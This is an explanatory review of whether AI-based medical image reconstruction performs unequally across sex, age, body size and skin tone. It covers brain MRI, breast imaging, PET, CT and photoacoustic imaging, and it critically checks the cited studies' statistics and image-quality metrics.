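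### Brain MRI in women and men

Du and colleagues used OASIS, a public collection of brain scans from 256 women and 160 men aged 18 to 96, of whom 100 had very mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Of the 416 people, 156 were under 40, 82 were between 40 and 65, and 178 were older. The researchers split them into six groups by age and sex. The smallest group, middle-aged men, had 27 members, so they drew 27 people from each group, or 162 in all. They used five people from each group as a test set of 30, leaving 132 for training and for checking progress during training. The test set had equal numbers of women and men in each age group, so a difference in results between the sexes could not be due to one sex having more people in the younger groups.

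To imitate a fast scan, the researchers deleted lines at random from complete k-space data. They then trained a U-Net to restore the 122 central slices of each brain, and did this in three ways:

- **Random sample.** The network learned from 132 people drawn without regard to age or sex.
- **Balanced training set.** It learned from the 132 people with 22 in each group.
- **Balanced batches.** It learned from the balanced set, and every batch also had equal numbers from each group. A batch is the handful of images, here six, that the network processes before each adjustment of its weights.

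They ran each version five times with different divisions of the data, a procedure called five-fold cross-validation, and averaged the results. Women scored higher than men on both measures in all three versions:

| Training | Score | Women | Men | Gap | Kruskal–Wallis statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | SSIM | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.008 | 13.44 |
| Random sample | PSNR (dB) | 7.999 | 7.485 | 0.514 | 6.45 |
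| Balanced training set | SSIM | 0.876 | 0.870 | 0.006 | 10.90 |
| Balanced training set | PSNR (dB) | 8.006 | 7.509 | 0.497 | 6.01 |
| Balanced batches | SSIM | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.007 | 10.30 |
| Balanced batches | PSNR (dB) | 7.767 | 7.292 | 0.475 | 5.44 |

The Kruskal–Wallis test ranks all the patients by score and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are. All six values are above 3.84, a threshold that a comparison of two groups would exceed less than 5% of the time if the groups did not really differ.

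Age made a much larger difference to PSNR than sex did. With the random training sample, PSNR fell from 8.69 dB in young adults to 7.86 dB in middle-aged adults and 6.68 dB in older adults, a drop about four times the gap between women and men. In SSIM, the age gap (0.876 for young adults and 0.867 for older adults) was nearly the same size as the sex gap.

It is unclear how many patients these statistics are based on. Du and colleagues report a value of 78.91 for PSNR by age, but with 30 test patients the statistic cannot exceed about 26, even if every young adult scores above every middle-aged adult and every middle-aged adult above every older one. They probably pooled the five rounds, which would give 150 results. Cross-validation normally tests different people in each round, and 27 people per group is enough for five separate sets of five. If the rounds did test different people, the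 statistics are sound. They would then mean that a randomly chosen woman has a higher SSIM than a randomly chosen man about 67% of the time and a higher PSNR about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

If the same 30 people were used in every round, pooling counted each person five times and inflated the statistics roughly fivefold. Without that inflation, the values for sex with the random training sample would be about 2.6 for SSIM and 1.3 for PSNR, and neither would be significant. It is unclear from the paper which reading is correct, though the first reading is more likely.

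The paper's standard deviations for PSNR can also mislead, because at about 0.1 dB they are too small to be the spread between patients. The averages for young and old patients are 2 dB apart, so the standard deviation across all patients must be at least 0.8 dB. The gap between women and men is only half a decibel, so their scores overlap heavily. A reader who took 0.1 dB as the spread between patients would wrongly conclude that almost every woman scored above almost every man. The printed figures may be the variation between the five rounds.

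### Did unbalanced training data cause the gap?

OASIS has more women than men, and women got the better scores. To test whether this imbalance caused the gap, Du and colleagues balanced the training set by sex, which reduced the PSNR gap by only 3%. Balancing the batches as well reduced it by 8%. They conclude that imbalance may contribute to the gap but is not its main source. The results support the second point, but the evidence for any contribution is weak because they did not test whether the small reductions were larger than expected by chance.

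Imbalance explains the age results even less well. Older adults were the largest group in the collection, at 43%, but had the worst scores. The middle-aged were the smallest group and scored in between. Balancing did not change the gap of about 2 dB between young and old.

These results don't show that imbalance is harmless in general, because the imbalance tested was mild. Women make up 61.5% of OASIS, so a random sample of 132 people would contain about 81 women on average, compared with 66 in the balanced set. A difference of 15 people can't show what would happen to a group that made up 5% or 10% of the training data. The networks were also trained on data from at most 132 people, which is a small number for a U-Net with 7.8 million adjustable weights, and a larger training set might have given a different result.

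Du and colleagues also write that balancing came at the expense of the dominant group. Their own table gives a different picture. Women's scores did not fall when the researchers balanced the training set. They fell with balanced batches, but men's fell by nearly as much, so that version made the images slightly worse for everybody and the gap barely moved. (The overall averages printed for the balanced training set are a copy of those for balanced batches and do not match the rows below them, so only the group figures are usable.)

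### Problems with the scores

The PSNR values that Du and colleagues report are hard to believe. A PSNR of 7.7 dB means that the typical pixel is wrong by about 41% of the peak brightness. If 60% of the frame is air, a black picture would score higher unless the typical brightness inside the head was above 65% of the peak. Wohlrapp and colleagues report 38 to 43 dB for their three reconstructors on brain scans at fourfold acceleration, and their lowest figure at sixteenfold acceleration is 31.8 dB. The squared error at 7.7 dB is more than 250 times that at 31.8 dB. The two studies used different types of scan, and Du and colleagues do not give their acceleration factor, but neither could explain such a large gap.

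Their SSIM of 0.87 also suggests that the images were far better than a PSNR of 8 dB implies. Mandel and colleagues found a higher average SSIM, 0.959, for a commercial product at two- to fourfold acceleration, but an image with an SSIM of 0.87 still looks much like its reference. The low PSNR is most likely due to a mismatch of scale, for example a peak value in the formula that did not match the units of the images.

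If the researchers used the same wrong peak for everyone, the absolute PSNR values are meaningless, but the half-decibel gap still means that men's images had about 13% more squared error than women's. If the peak varied from patient to patient, a 6% difference in its average between the sexes would create the same gap even with no difference in error. SSIM is more reliable here because it uses the peak only in two small constants, and women's images also score better on it.

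A gap of 0.008 in SSIM is very small. Du and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the second or third decimal place may have no clinical meaning. They add that such differences could still cause errors when other software analyses the images, but they did not test this.

A more basic limitation is that the study has no conventional reconstruction for comparison, because its "baseline" is also a U-Net. Men's scans may have been harder to restore from the remaining lines by any method, in which case the U-Net could have narrowed an existing gap and the table would look the same. The study also simulated fast scans using samples from complete, successful scans. If women and men differ in how much they move, or older people move more than younger ones, the simulation will miss how those differences affect a real accelerated scan.

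### Head size as an explanation

Du and colleagues set aside the training data as an explanation and propose anatomy instead. They point to the difference in head size between women and men, and to plots showing that young adults had the largest brains relative to the skull. They suggest that the network learned patterns tied to head size and brain volume, and did worse where those patterns fitted less well.

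This explanation is a conjecture, and they say it needs further work. The plots show that anatomy differs by sex and age, but not that patients with smaller heads got better scores, which the explanation requires. The gap could also come entirely from how much of the frame the head fills, since filling an eighth more is enough to change PSNR by half a decibel, and the paper doesn't describe masking out the background.

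Existing data could test whether head size causes the gap in scores between women and men. If it does, head size should predict the score among men alone, and women and men with heads of the same size should score about the same. Any remaining gap would need another explanation.

For age, brain shrinkage may matter more than head size. As the brain shrinks, the grooves on its surface and the fluid-filled spaces inside it widen, and the network has to restore the boundaries between fluid and tissue, among other details, when lines of data are missing. Alzheimer's disease also shrinks the brain and mostly affects older people. The researchers included patients with and without it, to imitate a hospital that does not yet know the diagnosis, so part of the age gap could be due to the disease.

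### Breast ultrasound and tomosynthesis

Ultrasound tomography sends sound waves through the breast from many directions and records what arrives on the other side. Sound travels at different speeds in fat, gland and tumour, so a computer can map the breast from the recordings. *Toward Fair Ultrasound Computing Tomography* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies reconstruction by deep learning and lists among its keywords InversionNet, a network that converts the recorded waves directly into the map. A network of this type has no built-in step, like data consistency in MRI, that checks the map against the recordings, so its accuracy depends heavily on the patient resembling the training data.

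Sheng and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed unfairness between groups and that a single measure of fairness can mislead. They do not identify the groups or give the size of the differences in their abstract. Wohlrapp and colleagues, who cite the study, describe the disparities as significant and linked to "subgroup attributes", but are no more specific. Researchers have therefore found unequal reconstruction in a second type of scanner, but these sources give no figure to compare with the half decibel in brain MRI.

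In digital breast tomosynthesis, an X-ray tube swings over the compressed breast and takes a series of low-dose pictures, which a computer combines into slices. Each picture is noisy because the dose is low. In *Deep learning based tomosynthesis denoising*, Eckert, Wicklein and colleagues (2023) trained a network to remove the noise. For training, they took ordinary mammograms and used the physics of the X-ray system to simulate how the same breasts would look at a lower dose. They then tested whether the network worked equally well for breasts of different density and thickness.

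Eckert and colleagues tested the network on both clinical and simulated images. Clinics generally give thicker and denser breasts more radiation, so comparing thick with thin breasts in clinical images also compares high with low doses. In simulated images, which they made with software for virtual clinical trials, any breast can be given any dose, so they could separate the two influences. The network improved noisier images more. It worked better for certain types of breast on the simulated images, but equally well for all types on the clinical images, as measured by SSIM.

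These two results can both be right, because the network may have a weakness that shows only in combinations of breast and dose that clinics currently avoid. But the main attraction of a denoiser is that it allows a lower dose, and a clinic that lowered the dose might reach those combinations. The clinical result also rests on SSIM alone. SSIM could be equal across breast types even if, in one type, the network erased more of the tiny calcium specks that can mark early cancer.

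### Body size in PET and CT

Larger bodies absorb more radiation and men are larger on average, so measurements can differ between the sexes before AI processes them. This can happen in positron emission tomography (PET), in which doctors inject a radioactive sugar that collects in tissue that uses a lot of energy, including many tumours, and the scanner counts the radiation that leaves the body. Weyts, Quak and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Denoising Improves and Homogenizes Patient [18F]FDG PET Image Quality*, examined images from 113 patients before and after processing them with SubtlePET, a commercial denoiser.

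Weyts and colleagues measured noise in the liver, which should look uniform, as the standard deviation of its brightness divided by the mean. Two readers also rated the images from 1 to 5. In the original images, quality was worse in larger patients on both measures, and the liver was noisier in men than in women. Denoising reduced average liver noise from 12.2% to 6.9% and raised the average rating from 3.6 to 4.8. Noise also rose less steeply with body weight after denoising, and the researchers conclude that the software made image quality more even between patients.

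These results could simply mean that the program removed 43% of the noise from every patient's images. The standard deviation of liver noise between patients fell from 1.6 to 0.9 percentage points, but was 13% of the average in both cases, as it would be after a uniform cut. Such a cut would reduce noise of 15% in one patient and 10% in another to 8.5% and 5.7%. The gap would shrink from 5 points to 2.8, but the first patient would still have one and a half times as much noise as the second. The slope of noise with body weight would also fall by 43%. The ratings became more similar too, but their average was 4.8 on a scale that ends at 5, which left most patients no room to differ.

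A smaller absolute gap is still useful, because a remaining difference may not matter once noise is too low to interfere with reading the image. However, the figures do not establish that the network helped larger patients more than smaller ones. The abstract also does not compare men with women after denoising, so it does not show whether the gap between them closed.

Two of the 371 lesions were visible in the original images but not in the denoised ones. In the most active lesions, denoising also lowered the measured peak uptake of the sugar, which doctors use to judge whether a treatment is working, by an average of 7.7%. If that error were larger in one sex or in larger patients, comparing how smooth the images are would not reveal it.

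CT has the same physics, and one recent study compared patients by weight. In *Improved image quality and greater diagnostic suitability in myocardial delayed enhancement CT*, Yamazaki, Ichikawa and colleagues (2026) studied scans taken some minutes after an injection of contrast agent to show scarring in the heart muscle. They reconstructed each of 108 patients' scans twice from the same data, once with a conventional method and once with a deep learning product. Two radiologists rated the images from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers divided the patients into two equal groups at the median weight of 60.9 kg.

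| Radiologist | Weight group | Conventional | Deep learning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lighter | 3.5 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| First | Heavier | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | Lighter | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Second | Heavier | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Unlike the brain MRI study, this one includes a conventional reconstruction of the same scans. Image quality differed very little between weight groups, both before and after AI was applied. The two radiologists disagreed with each other far more than the weight groups differed.

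Two features of the study make it a lenient test. The patients were light, averaging 60.5 kg, so even the heavier group included few people who would be hard to scan. Yamazaki and colleagues also included only patients whose scarring was visible on the CT images, which would have excluded any large patient whose scan was too noisy to show the scar. The paper reports no comparison between the 79 men and 29 women in the study.

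In *Evaluation of image quality between hybrid iterative reconstruction and deep learning reconstruction*, Jacob, Panakkal and colleagues (2026) tested 50 patients in India with a body mass index of at most about 18.5, the usual limit for underweight. On abdominal CT, a deep learning reconstructor reduced noise by 4% to 7% compared with a conventional method, and the median ratings for sharpness, contrast and noise rose from 4 to 5. Noise fell by 21% in the heart study, but the two studies used different manufacturers' products at different strengths on different parts of the body, so the smaller reduction cannot be safely linked to the FDA's finding that a CT denoiser helped children less than adults. The Indian study had no heavier group on the same scanner, so it can show that thin patients benefit but not whether they benefit less than heavier patients.

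### Race

None of these studies scored reconstructed images by race. Du and colleagues had no racial data from OASIS, and they note that their balanced training set may therefore have been unbalanced by race. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that scored reconstructed images by race, although one may exist.

Unlike photoacoustic imaging, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound do not depend on light passing through the skin, so a racial gap in their image quality would have to come from some other difference between the groups, possibly breast density. Wang and Qiu, in a paper on ultrasound tomography, note that Asian women have denser breasts on average, so a denoiser that did worse on dense breasts would do worse for Asian women as a group. The gap between racial groups would be smaller than the gap between dense and non-dense breasts, because each group includes women with both.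 If SSIM were 0.02 lower for dense breasts, and 60% of one group and 40% of another had them, the gap between the groups would be 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004, so a comparison by race could easily miss a difference that a comparison by density would find.

Body composition is another possible cause of differences in image quality. Fat and muscle absorb X-rays differently, so two patients with the same body mass index can give different images. An earlier study had found that deep learning reconstruction improved CT images across a range of body sizes. Jacob and colleagues chose their patients partly because South Asians tend to have more body fat and less lean tissue than that study's population. But all their patients came from a single hospital in India and they had no comparison group, so they could show only that the software works there.

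The first direct measurement of reconstruction quality by race may not require new patients. Wohlrapp and colleagues reconstructed chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and released their code. They tabulate self-reported race for 56,810 patients, but they report PSNR only for all patients together and use race only to compare the diagnostic model's errors. Someone could group the same reconstructions by race and measure image quality in each group, as long as the measurement accounted for differences in how much of the frame the body fills.

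## Does skin colour affect images made with light?

Skin colour affects photoacoustic imaging, in which a scanner sends light into the body and records the sound that the light produces. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin darker, absorbs part of the light before it reaches the tissue that doctors want to see. The findings do not apply to MRI or X-ray, which send no light through the skin. Photoacoustic imaging is still a useful case because the gap in image quality between skin colours has a known physical cause, and researchers have shown that the choice of reconstruction method can shrink it. Most of the methods they compared are fixed formulas rather than trained AI, so unbalanced training data can't explain the gap.

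### From a light pulse to an image

A scan starts with a laser pulse that lasts a few billionths of a second. The light is usually near-infrared, which scatters less in tissue than visible light. Haemoglobin, melanin, fat and water absorb some of it and warm very slightly. The warmed tissue expands and gives off a pressure wave, which ultrasound detectors on the skin record.

Light crosses the tissue almost instantly, so the wave's arrival time depends on how far the sound travelled. Sound covers about 1.5 mm per microsecond in tissue, so a wave from a blood vessel 15 mm deep reaches a detector directly above it after about 10 microseconds. A computer combines the arrival times at many detectors to work out where each wave began.

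Schillinger, Schlereth and colleagues (2026), in *Tissue-Aware Digital Twins for Fluence and Skin Tone Modeling in Photoacoustic Imaging*, write the strength of the wave at its starting point as

$$p_0 = \Gamma\,\mu_a\,\Phi$$

Here Φ is the amount of light that reaches that point, μₐ is how strongly the tissue there absorbs it, and Γ is how efficiently heat turns into pressure. Doctors want μₐ because it depends on how much blood is present, but the scanner measures only the product of all three. If half as much light reaches a vessel, the vessel appears to hold half as much blood.

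Else, Loreno and colleagues (2026) report in *The confounding effects of skin colour in photoacoustic imaging* that regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan have recently approved photoacoustic systems. One use is breast cancer diagnosis, where the pattern and oxygen level of blood vessels help to tell malignant lumps from benign ones.

### How melanin degrades the image

Part of the problem is that darker skin absorbs more of the light before it reaches the tissue below. *Effects of skin tone on photoacoustic imaging and oximetry* (Else, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) simulated a blood vessel under skin of each Fitzpatrick type. The Fitzpatrick scale is a questionnaire about sunburn and tanning that sorts people from type I (always burns) to type VI (deeply pigmented). At a wavelength of 700 nanometres (nm), the outer skin of type VI absorbed about eleven times as much energy as that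 of type I, and the signal from the vessel was 40% weaker.

The energy absorbed by melanin also produces ultrasound in dark skin. This wave travels down into the body, bounces off boundaries between tissues and returns to the detectors. The computer puts these echoes, called clutter, at the wrong depth. A wave that starts 10 mm down travels 10 mm to the surface, but a wave that starts in the skin and reflects at that depth travels 20 mm, so its echo appears at 20 mm.

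In their 2026 study of 42 volunteers in Cambridge, Else and colleagues saw this as a bright line in the upper arms of people with darker skin, at twice the depth of the boundary between fat and muscle. They then processed the same recordings as if the skin were an ultrasound transmitter. For people with very dark skin, the result looked much like an ordinary ultrasound scan, which is strong evidence that the clutter starts in the skin.

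Clutter can also hide the loss of light. At 700 nm, the average signal in the upper-arm muscle was 4.8 times as strong under the darkest skin as under the lightest, although less light got through the skin. Judged by brightness alone, the images taken through darker skin would have seemed better.

### Measuring skin tone

The Cambridge team measured each volunteer's skin with a colorimeter, a device that shines light on the skin and analyses the reflection. From its readings they calculated the individual typology angle (ITA):

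$$\text{ITA} = \frac{180}{\pi}\,\arctan\!\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right)$$

*L*\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and *b*\* runs from blue to yellow. If *b*\* is 15, a lightness of 65 gives an angle of 45° and a lightness of 40 gives −34°. Researchers commonly call skin above 55° very light, 41° to 55° light, 28° to 41° intermediate, 10° to 28° tan, −30° to 10° brown, and below −30° dark.

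ITA is more informative here than a race label because it tracks the pigment that absorbs the light. Among the Cambridge volunteers, it accounted for 89% of the variation in the 700 nm signal from the skin of the neck. People of the same race can differ widely in skin tone, and even a single Fitzpatrick type covers a broad range. The six volunteers of type V had ITAs from −1° to −64°. Skin tone also varies within one person. A volunteer with vitiligo, which removes pigment from patches of skin, measured 27° on one part of the neck and 1° on another. Researchers who study pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen with light, told ConsultantLive in *skin pigmentation may impact capability of pulse oximeters* that race affects health but "is not the same thing as skin pigmentation".

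Broad skin-tone categories can also hide differences. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that, for one diagnostic model, the accuracy gap grew from 8.1 to 11.2 percentage points when the researchers used six groups instead of three. Part of that increase may be due to chance, since the largest difference among six small groups tends to exceed the largest among three bigger ones.

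ITA has its own weakness because it describes colour but not its cause. Rasquinha, Gubbi and Lediju Bell (2024) note in *Impact of skin tone on target size detectability in photoacoustic breast imaging* that blood flow or veins near the surface can also change ITA.

### A reconstruction method that narrows the gap

Fernandes, Uliana and colleagues at the University of São Paulo and Johns Hopkins University scanned the radial artery in the forearms of 18 men for *Mitigating skin tone bias in linear array in vivo photoacoustic imaging* (2023). They reconstructed each recording in two ways. The conventional method, based on the fast Fourier transform (FFT), shows how strong the sound from each point was. The alternative, short-lag spatial coherence (SLSC) beamforming, shows how similar the signals from each point were at neighbouring detectors.

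For each point in the image, SLSC shifts the detectors' recordings in time so that a wave from that point would line up in all of them. It then calculates the correlation between detectors *m* places apart and adds up the results for small separations:

$$\hat R(m) = \frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{i=1}^{N-m}\frac{\sum_n s_i(n)\,s_{i+m}(n)}{\sqrt{\sum_n s_i^2(n)\,\sum_n s_{i+m}^2(n)}} \qquad\qquad \text{pixel} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat R(m)$$

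*N* is the number of detectors (128), *sᵢ*(*n*) is the shifted recording of detector *i* at moment *n*, and *M* is 12. Neighbouring detectors record nearly the same signal from a wave that came from the point, so the correlation is close to 1. Clutter arrives from many directions at once, so its recordings match poorly.

Dividing by the strength of the recordings makes the result much less sensitive to lost light. Suppose two detectors record the same wave with power *S*, plus clutter with power *C* that does not match between them. Their correlation is then *S*/(*S* + *C*). With *S* = 100 and *C* = 1, it is 0.99. Halving the light halves the height of the wave and cuts its power to 25, but the correlation only falls to 0.96. If the clutter power also rises to 20, the correlation drops to 0.56. SLSC therefore works well when an artery is dim, but less well when strong clutter obscures it.

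| Median values | Conventional | SLSC |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, light skin | −16.2 dB | −17.0 dB |
| Clutter, dark skin | −7.9 dB | −14.0 dB |
| Increase from light to dark | 8.3 dB | 3.0 dB |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, worst to best skin-tone group | 9.0 to 13.6 dB | 14.7 to 18.4 dB |

Clutter is given as a percentage of the artery signal of the man with the lightest skin. It rose from about 15% in light skin to 40% in dark skin in the conventional images, and from 14% to 20% with SLSC. Both images of each arm came from the same recording, so only the reconstruction can explain the difference.

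SLSC did less to even out the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the artery's average signal divided by the variation in the background. It raised everyone's SNR, by a median of 3.8 dB, but the gap between the best and worst groups shrank only from 4.6 to 3.7 dB. Fernandes and colleagues also report that the SNR of SLSC images in the darkest skin did not differ significantly from that of conventional images in the lightest. With three men in one group and two in the other, only a very large difference would have been significant.

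SLSC can't be used to estimate blood oxygen, because that calculation needs the signal strengths that the method divides out. Fernandes and colleagues suggest using SLSC to find a vessel and then taking the signal strengths from the conventional image, although melanin would still distort them.

### Small targets in a simulated breast

Breast cancer diagnosis depends on vessels much smaller than those in the forearm experiment. Rasquinha and colleagues, also at Johns Hopkins, simulated a ball of blood centred 8.6 mm below the skin of a very dense breast. They used 11 diameters from 0.5 to 3 mm, 18 skin tones from 60° to −54°, and wavelengths of 757, 800 and 1064 nm. They reconstructed each of the 594 combinations with the FFT method, SLSC and delay-and-sum. Delay-and-sum lines up the recordings as SLSC does but then adds them together.

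At 757 and 800 nm, all three methods failed for dark skin. The highest mean SNRs were between 2.38 (7.5 dB) and 4.21 (12.5 dB), and balls of every size were hard to see. SLSC at 1064 nm made balls of every size visible under every skin tone, with a mean SNR of up to 10.01 (20 dB).

The longer wavelength helps because melanin absorbs less of it. The simulation used this formula for the skin, with wavelength λ in nanometres:

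$$\mu_a = 45.4 \times 10^{-0.004\lambda} \times 10^{-0.014\,\text{ITA}} \;\; \text{per mm}$$

Increasing the wavelength from 757 to 1064 nm cuts absorption by a factor of 17 for everyone. The darkest skin still absorbs about 40 times as much as the lightest, but at 1064 nm it absorbs only about as much as intermediate skin does at 757 nm. Real scans of the Cambridge volunteers offer some support, since the radial artery was distinguishable in every volunteer at 950 nm and above.

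Water absorbs more light at 1064 nm, and the simulated breast was under water, so less light reached the skin. With the FFT method, this made the images poor for all skin tones, so the gap between them was small even though no group got better images.

It is unclear why SLSC failed for dark skin at 757 and 800 nm here when it had worked in the forearm at similar wavelengths. Rasquinha and colleagues suggest the reason is the tissue, which is mostly muscle in the forearm and mostly fat and gland in the breast. Depth may also matter, because the radial artery was only about 3 mm deep in the Cambridge volunteers.

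### Errors in blood oxygen

The scanner uses several wavelengths of light to estimate blood oxygen. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the longer ones. Linear unmixing, the standard calculation, finds the mixture of the two that best fits the measured signals. Melanin absorbs short wavelengths most, so a smaller share of that light reaches the blood. This distortion is called spectral colouring.

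In an invented example, blood is 80% oxygenated. Haemoglobin without oxygen gives a signal of 2 at a short wavelength and 1 at a long one, while haemoglobin with oxygen gives 1 at the short wavelength and 2 at the long one.

| | Short-wavelength signal | Long-wavelength signal | Estimated oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 1.2 | 1.8 | 80% |
| Melanin removes 10% of the short-wavelength light | 1.08 | 1.8 | 88% |
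| Clutter from the skin adds 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68% |

Lost light makes the oxygen estimate too high, while clutter makes it too low because the unmixing step attributes sound from melanin to haemoglobin without oxygen. These opposing effects may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the estimate was too high or too low.

Both patterns appeared in the Cambridge volunteers. In the radial artery, estimated oxygen rose as skin darkened among the 25 people with an ITA above 10°. Among the 16 below 10°, it tended to fall, but the values varied too much for the trend to be significant. In the upper-arm muscle, the estimate stayed level across lighter skin tones and fell significantly across darker ones. Else and colleagues warn that clutter can look like a blood vessel low in oxygen, which is a sign of cancer in the breast.

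Because volunteers differ in more than skin tone, Bulthuis, Lubbers and colleagues built four model breasts that were identical except for the pigment in the outer layer (*Impact of skin pigmentation on photoacoustic tomography*, 2026). They scanned the models in a machine with detectors all around the breast. The difference in signal between 720 and 870 nm, which helps to separate the two forms of haemoglobin, was 22% smaller in the darkest model than in the one without pigment. Clutter was minimal, and the researchers suggest that scanning from all sides may reduce it. A real breast would be a harder test, because the models were almost uniform inside and had few boundaries to produce echoes.

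### Corrections, with and without trained AI

Else and colleagues calculated how much light of each wavelength gets through skin of a given ITA and divided the images by the result. After this correction, skin tone was no longer significantly linked to estimated oxygen in the artery for people with an ITA above 10°. The muscle estimate was already level across lighter skin tones, so there was little to correct. The method did not work for people with darker skin, whose images were the worst and were dominated by clutter.

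An earlier Cambridge attempt used machine learning, but only to estimate oxygen from images that a conventional method had already reconstructed. For this approach, called learned unmixing, Else and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on 500 simulated pieces of tissue with known oxygen levels. Going by the fitted slope, the linear unmixing estimate for fully oxygenated blood differed by about 8 percentage points between the lightest and darkest simulated skin. With learned unmixing, the difference was about 6 points. When the blood held less oxygen, which is when doctors most need an accurate estimate, a larger error that depended on skin tone remained.

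Tests on physical models and animals were less conclusive. In tubes of blood surrounded by a melanin layer, the learned estimate did not rise significantly with melanin, but the uncertainty was so wide that the bias could have been several times larger than with linear unmixing. The researchers saw no clear improvement in mice with pigmented skin. Training data may be part of the reason, since melanin-containing particles made up at most 5% of the outer skin in the training simulations, but 6.6% to 40% in the models for Fitzpatrick types III to VI. More varied training could help with spectral colouring, but it would not correct the artefacts in the reconstructed images.

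Schillinger and colleagues used a U-Net to outline skin, fat and muscle on an ultrasound image taken during the same scan. They used the outlines to build a computer model of each patient's tissue, estimated melanin from the skin's photoacoustic signal, and simulated how much light reached each point. Dividing the image by that amount weakened the correlation between skin type and the 700 nm muscle signal from −0.35 to −0.07, which was no longer significant. When they gave everyone the same melanin level, the correlation was −0.44, so the benefit came from measuring melanin and not from the U-Net alone. They had set the melanin scale using the lightest and darkest groups in the same test data, which makes the result look better than it might on new patients. They also excluded people with Fitzpatrick type VI skin, because there were only three and their images contained clutter that the method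 does not correct.

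## Does a change in image quality change the diagnosis for some groups?

A difference in image quality affects a patient's care only if it changes what a doctor or a diagnostic model concludes from the scan. Wohlrapp and colleagues ran diagnostic models on AI-reconstructed images and compared the errors by sex, age and race. Diagnostic accuracy mostly held up even when image quality fell sharply, but the gap between women and men tended to widen a little. Nearly all the evidence on groups comes from this experiment, which they presented at a conference in July 2026. A search of papers from April 2026 onwards found no attempt to repeat it.

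### How the experiment worked

The study used two public collections. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 findings, and the researchers used the 12 that describe disease. UCSF-PDGM, from the University of California, San Francisco, contains MRI scans of 501 people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, with each tumour's outline, type and grade. The researchers used 70% of the patients for training, 20% for testing and 10% for tuning.

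They then took four steps:

1. They degraded the images. For X-rays, they added the random noise expected from 100,000, 10,000 or 3,000 photons. For MRI, they computed k-space from the finished images and kept only samples along lines through its centre, like the spokes of a wheel, at acceleration factors of 4, 8 and 16.
2. They trained a U-Net, a GAN and a diffusion model to turn the degraded images back into the originals.
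3. They gave the reconstructions to fixed diagnostic models that had learned only from original images. One model scored each X-ray for the 12 findings. For MRI, one model predicted the tumour's type, another predicted its grade, and a third drew its outline.
4. They compared the errors between groups with the errors on the original images, using the EODD for classification and the skewed error ratio for outlines. This step used only the middle levels of damage, 10,000 photons and eightfold acceleration.

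### Accuracy held while PSNR fell

The table gives PSNR and diagnostic accuracy at the mildest and most severe levels of damage. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Reconstructor | PSNR (dB) | Diagnostic score | Score on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
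| MRI | U-Net | 42.9 → 31.8 | Dice 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.72 |
| MRI | GAN | 37.7 → 32.3 | Dice 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MRI | Diffusion | 40.2 → 34.6 | Dice 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.72 |
| X-ray | U-Net | 31.6 → 28.9 | Mean AUROC 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.85 |
| X-ray | GAN | 30.2 → 27.4 | Mean AUROC 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.85 |
| X-ray | Diffusion | 30.0 → 26.8 | Mean AUROC 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.85 |

On X-rays, PSNR fell by about 3 dB, which doubles the squared error, while mean AUROC changed by about 1%. On MRI, the U-Net's PSNR fell by 11 dB, which multiplies the squared error by nearly 13, and its Dice score fell from 0.72 to 0.67, a loss of 7%. Wohlrapp and colleagues write that the Dice score varied by no more than about 3%, but in their own table this is true only of the GAN and the diffusion model.

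PSNR was also a poor guide to which reconstructor was best for diagnosis. On X-rays, the diffusion model had the lowest PSNR at every noise level, but its mean AUROC always matched or exceeded the others'. On MRI at sixteenfold acceleration, however, PSNR and the Dice score gave the same ranking of the three reconstructors.

On X-rays, losses were larger than average for findings that were already hard to detect. At the highest noise level, AUROC for an enlarged heart was still 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.91 on the original images. For lung lesions, it fell from 0.80 to 0.77 with both the U-Net and the GAN. The largest drop, from 0.83 to 0.78 with the GAN, was for "pleural other", a catch-all label for less common abnormalities of the lining around the lungs. This means that in pairs of one healthy and one sick patient, the model ranked the healthy patient higher 22% of the time instead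 of 17%. Size may partly explain the difference between findings, because an enlarged heart fills much of the image and a lung lesion may cover only a few pixels.

The results for tumour type and grade are too erratic to interpret closely. AUROC for tumour type was 0.79 on the original images and 0.83 on the GAN's reconstructions at eightfold acceleration, even though deleting seven eighths of the data cannot add information about the tumour. A fixed classifier can sometimes do better on a smoother image, but with only about 100 test patients, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

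Wohlrapp and colleagues conclude that the reconstructions kept the information needed for these diagnoses. That seems right for the large findings, because a fixed model could not have stayed accurate without that information, but smaller findings need a separate test.

### Higher scores without better detection

In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), Yu, Zeng and colleagues, all at the FDA at the time, tested very small targets. They placed either a short line or a pair of dots in synthetic brain images and used a model observer, a program that stands in for a human reader on a narrow visual task, to tell which was there. To stop it from outperforming people, they trained it only on types of target that a human reader had identified correctly every time.

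At an acceleration factor of 4.9, the U-Net's images had higher PSNR and SSIM than a conventional reconstruction of the same data, and the model observer did slightly better with them on the shortest targets. The observer's AUROC was still about 25% lower than with a full scan for 4 mm targets and 5% lower for 5 mm targets. The U-Net had recovered some of the lost detail, but PSNR and SSIM did not show how much was still missing.

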